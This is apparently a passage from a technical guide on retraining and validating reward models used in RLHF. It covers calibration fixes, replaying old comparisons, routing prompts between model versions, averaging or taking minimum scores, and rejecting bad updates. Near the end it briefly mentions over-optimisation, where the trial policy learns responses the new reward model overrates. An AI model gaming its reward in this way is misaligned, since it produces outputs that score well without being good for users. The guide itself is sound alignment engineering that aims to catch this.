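The scores on fresh responses show no unexplained change. People also read 300 replies to safety prompts from each of the two trial policies. They find nine unsafe replies or needless refusals from the policy trained with the new version and ten from the other. The expert testers report no new problems. The developer approves the retrained version but keeps the old reward model and the current policy in case the full training run goes wrong.

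### Responding to a failure

If only calibration fails, the developer can recalibrate the affected slices without retraining the reward model. But a temperature stored separately does not change the scores themselves, so if the policy's training depends on their size, the developer must also correct the scores or the KL penalty. If different slices need different corrections, the developer should then do another trial run.

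If accuracy has fallen on a few identifiable kinds of comparison, the best response is usually to retrain with more earlier comparisons of those kinds. Cumulative retraining is the safest option if the developer has enough compute. Increasing the share of replayed comparisons takes less compute, and gradient projection is an unproven alternative. Retraining won't help if the old and new labels contradict each other, so the developer must first relabel the old comparisons or remove those that no longer apply. The developer should also test each new attempt on fresh pairs.

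When an update brings valuable gains but retraining doesn't restore one slice, the developer can keep using the old version for prompts in that slice. As with separate temperatures, the choice of version must depend on the prompt alone. The two versions also need comparable score spreads, or one kind of prompt will have too much influence on the policy. The developer has to rely on a classifier to recognise prompts in the slice. If it misses 10% of safety prompts, for example, the updated version will score those despite being worse on them.

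Combining the scores of different reward model versions avoids the need for a classifier. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all reward models trained so far, and also using the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging was not significantly better than using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, both methods came close to the results of training on all the data. Using the lowest score would keep a response's score down when the new version overrates it but an old one does not, provided the developer has first put their scores on a common scale and zero point. It would also preserve the old version's mistakes, so it is better as a temporary measure.

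The developer should reject the update if several unrelated slices have got worse, if nobody can explain the failure, or if people judge the trial policy worse than the starting one. If the updated model passed the legacy tests and failed only in the trial, over-optimisation is a more likely cause than forgetting. Adding old comparisons may then help little, so the developer should collect new ones on the responses that the trial policy learned to write.

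Keeping the old reward model has risks too, because it may be unreliable on the responses the current policy produces. Until a better version is ready, the developer can train the policy for fewer steps with a stronger KL penalty, or leave it as it is.
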